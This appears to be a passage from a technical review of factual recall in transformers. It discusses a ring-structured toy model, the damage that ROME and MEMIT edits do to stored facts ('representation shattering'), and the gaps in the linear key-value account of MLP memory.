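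Grammatical edits are good evidence against using editability to identify stored knowledge. Whether the edited patterns count as knowledge depends partly on what the word requires. If knowledge must carry over to reversed statements and consequences, the missed consequences of rank-one edits suggest that the patterns don't qualify. But a model could store a fact as a pattern that it uses to answer some questions and not others, and the linear account requires only that.

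### A small model whose facts are known

Nobody knows the full list of facts in a large language model or how they relate. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, built a setting where both are known. They arranged the same 2,048 made-up entities on three rings, in a different random order on each. Each ring has eight relations, one for each move of one to four steps clockwise or anticlockwise. That gives 49,152 facts of the form "two steps clockwise from entity A is entity C". They trained a two-layer transformer on random walks through these facts.

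The model recalled 94% to 99% of the facts, depending on the ring. For some pairs of opposite facts, the training text included only one, such as "one step clockwise from A is B" without the reverse. The model answered questions about the missing facts just as well. It also answered 79% to 94% of questions that combined two relations in ways not shown in training. A table of separate key–value pairs could not do this. After the model had read the relation, its internal states for the entities formed a ring in the right order, so much of its knowledge lay in how the states were arranged.

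Nishi and colleagues also checked whether the first MLP layer behaved like a key–value memory by projecting its inputs and outputs onto two dimensions. Prompts that led to the same entity on the same ring had similar inputs and outputs, and prompts for an unrelated fact lay elsewhere. This is compatible with the key–value account, as they say, but a two-dimensional projection of a few facts is a weak test.

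The clustering also suggests that part of the lookup may happen before the MLP. "Two steps from A" and "one step from B" can lead to the same entity C. If such prompts already have similar representations when they reach the MLP, then the embeddings and the first attention layer have partly identified C, and the MLP's pairs would be a late stage of the lookup.

Next, they used ROME to replace one fact's answer with a false one, at varying distances from the true answer on the ring. The table shows the average change in recall, in percentage points, on the ring containing the edited fact and on a ring not involved in the edit. The distortion score measures how much the edit changed the distances between all pairs of entities, $\|D_* - D_\varnothing\| / \|D_\varnothing\|$, where $D_\varnothing$ and $D_*$ are the matrices of those distances before and after the edit.

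| Steps between the true and false answers | Recall, edited ring | Recall, unrelated ring | Distortion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.5 | −1.8 | 1.8 |
| 2 | −67.0 | −67.0 | 21.9 |
| 3 | −77.1 | −76.1 | 26.2 |
| 4 | −77.9 | −77.9 | 27.9 |

A single edit could erase most of the model's knowledge, including facts on unrelated rings. In visualizations of the model's internal states, the ring broke up, which Nishi and colleagues call representation shattering. Even correcting a fact that the model had learned wrongly lowered recall by about 22 points. MEMIT, AlphaEdit and PMET did somewhat less damage, but their damage also grew with distance.

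The spread to other rings fits the linear account. The model has to fit 2,048 entities into only 24 numbers per token, so their keys must overlap heavily. In one example, Nishi and colleagues moved the same fact by different distances. The key and its leak ratios stayed the same, so the extra damage had to come from the value, which is also consistent with the leak formula.

The distortion score may overstate how much the arrangement itself changed. If the scores are plain ratios, as the formula defines them, a score of 22 means that the distances between entities became at least about 21 times as large overall, so much of the change would be an increase in scale. Enlarging all the states tenfold would give a score of 9 even with the ring intact. An editor that made smaller changes might preserve more of the ring.

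The small model is an extreme case, since a single ROME edit in GPT-2 XL rarely harms unrelated facts. Nishi and colleagues therefore also edited Llama-3 8B, whose states for the twelve months lie roughly on a ring. They used MEMIT to write 36 false statements about which month comes eight, nine or ten months after another. The further the false answers were from the true ones, the more the ring was distorted and the lower the model scored on a reasoning benchmark. But the edits gave each month three new answers. If the month's name supplied the key, as the wording of the statements suggests, the three edits would have assigned different values to the same key, which could harm the model without any effect on the ring.

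Most facts about landmarks and athletes have no such regular order, so the ring is a special case. But it shows how a model can encode information that no single stored pair contains.

### What the linear account leaves out

The linear account takes the key as given, but much of the computation may happen in forming it. The input matrix and the nonlinearity determine which subjects get similar keys and whether two names for one subject share a key. An editing method that changes only the output matrix leaves those keys unchanged.

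Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, build an MLP that stores triples of subject, relation and answer, and returns the third item when given the sum of the other two. The MLP squares its hidden activations, so that for a given subject and relation, the right answer scores 4 and every other answer scores 2. Without the squaring, all the answers would tie at 2, so this memory needs the nonlinearity to retrieve the fact.

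The formula also leaves out redundancy. It describes one matrix, so it doesn't show how much the other layers contribute to "Seattle". A strong edit can override the old answer whether the edited layer supplied all of it or none of it, which makes it less surprising that tracing a fact hardly predicts where an edit will work.

The linear account's third omission is attention. In that account, the value for the Space Needle includes its city, and later layers only extract it. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* reports that the attention heads which extract attributes often encode links between subjects and attributes in their weights. If so, part of the association between the Space Needle and Seattle is stored outside the MLPs.
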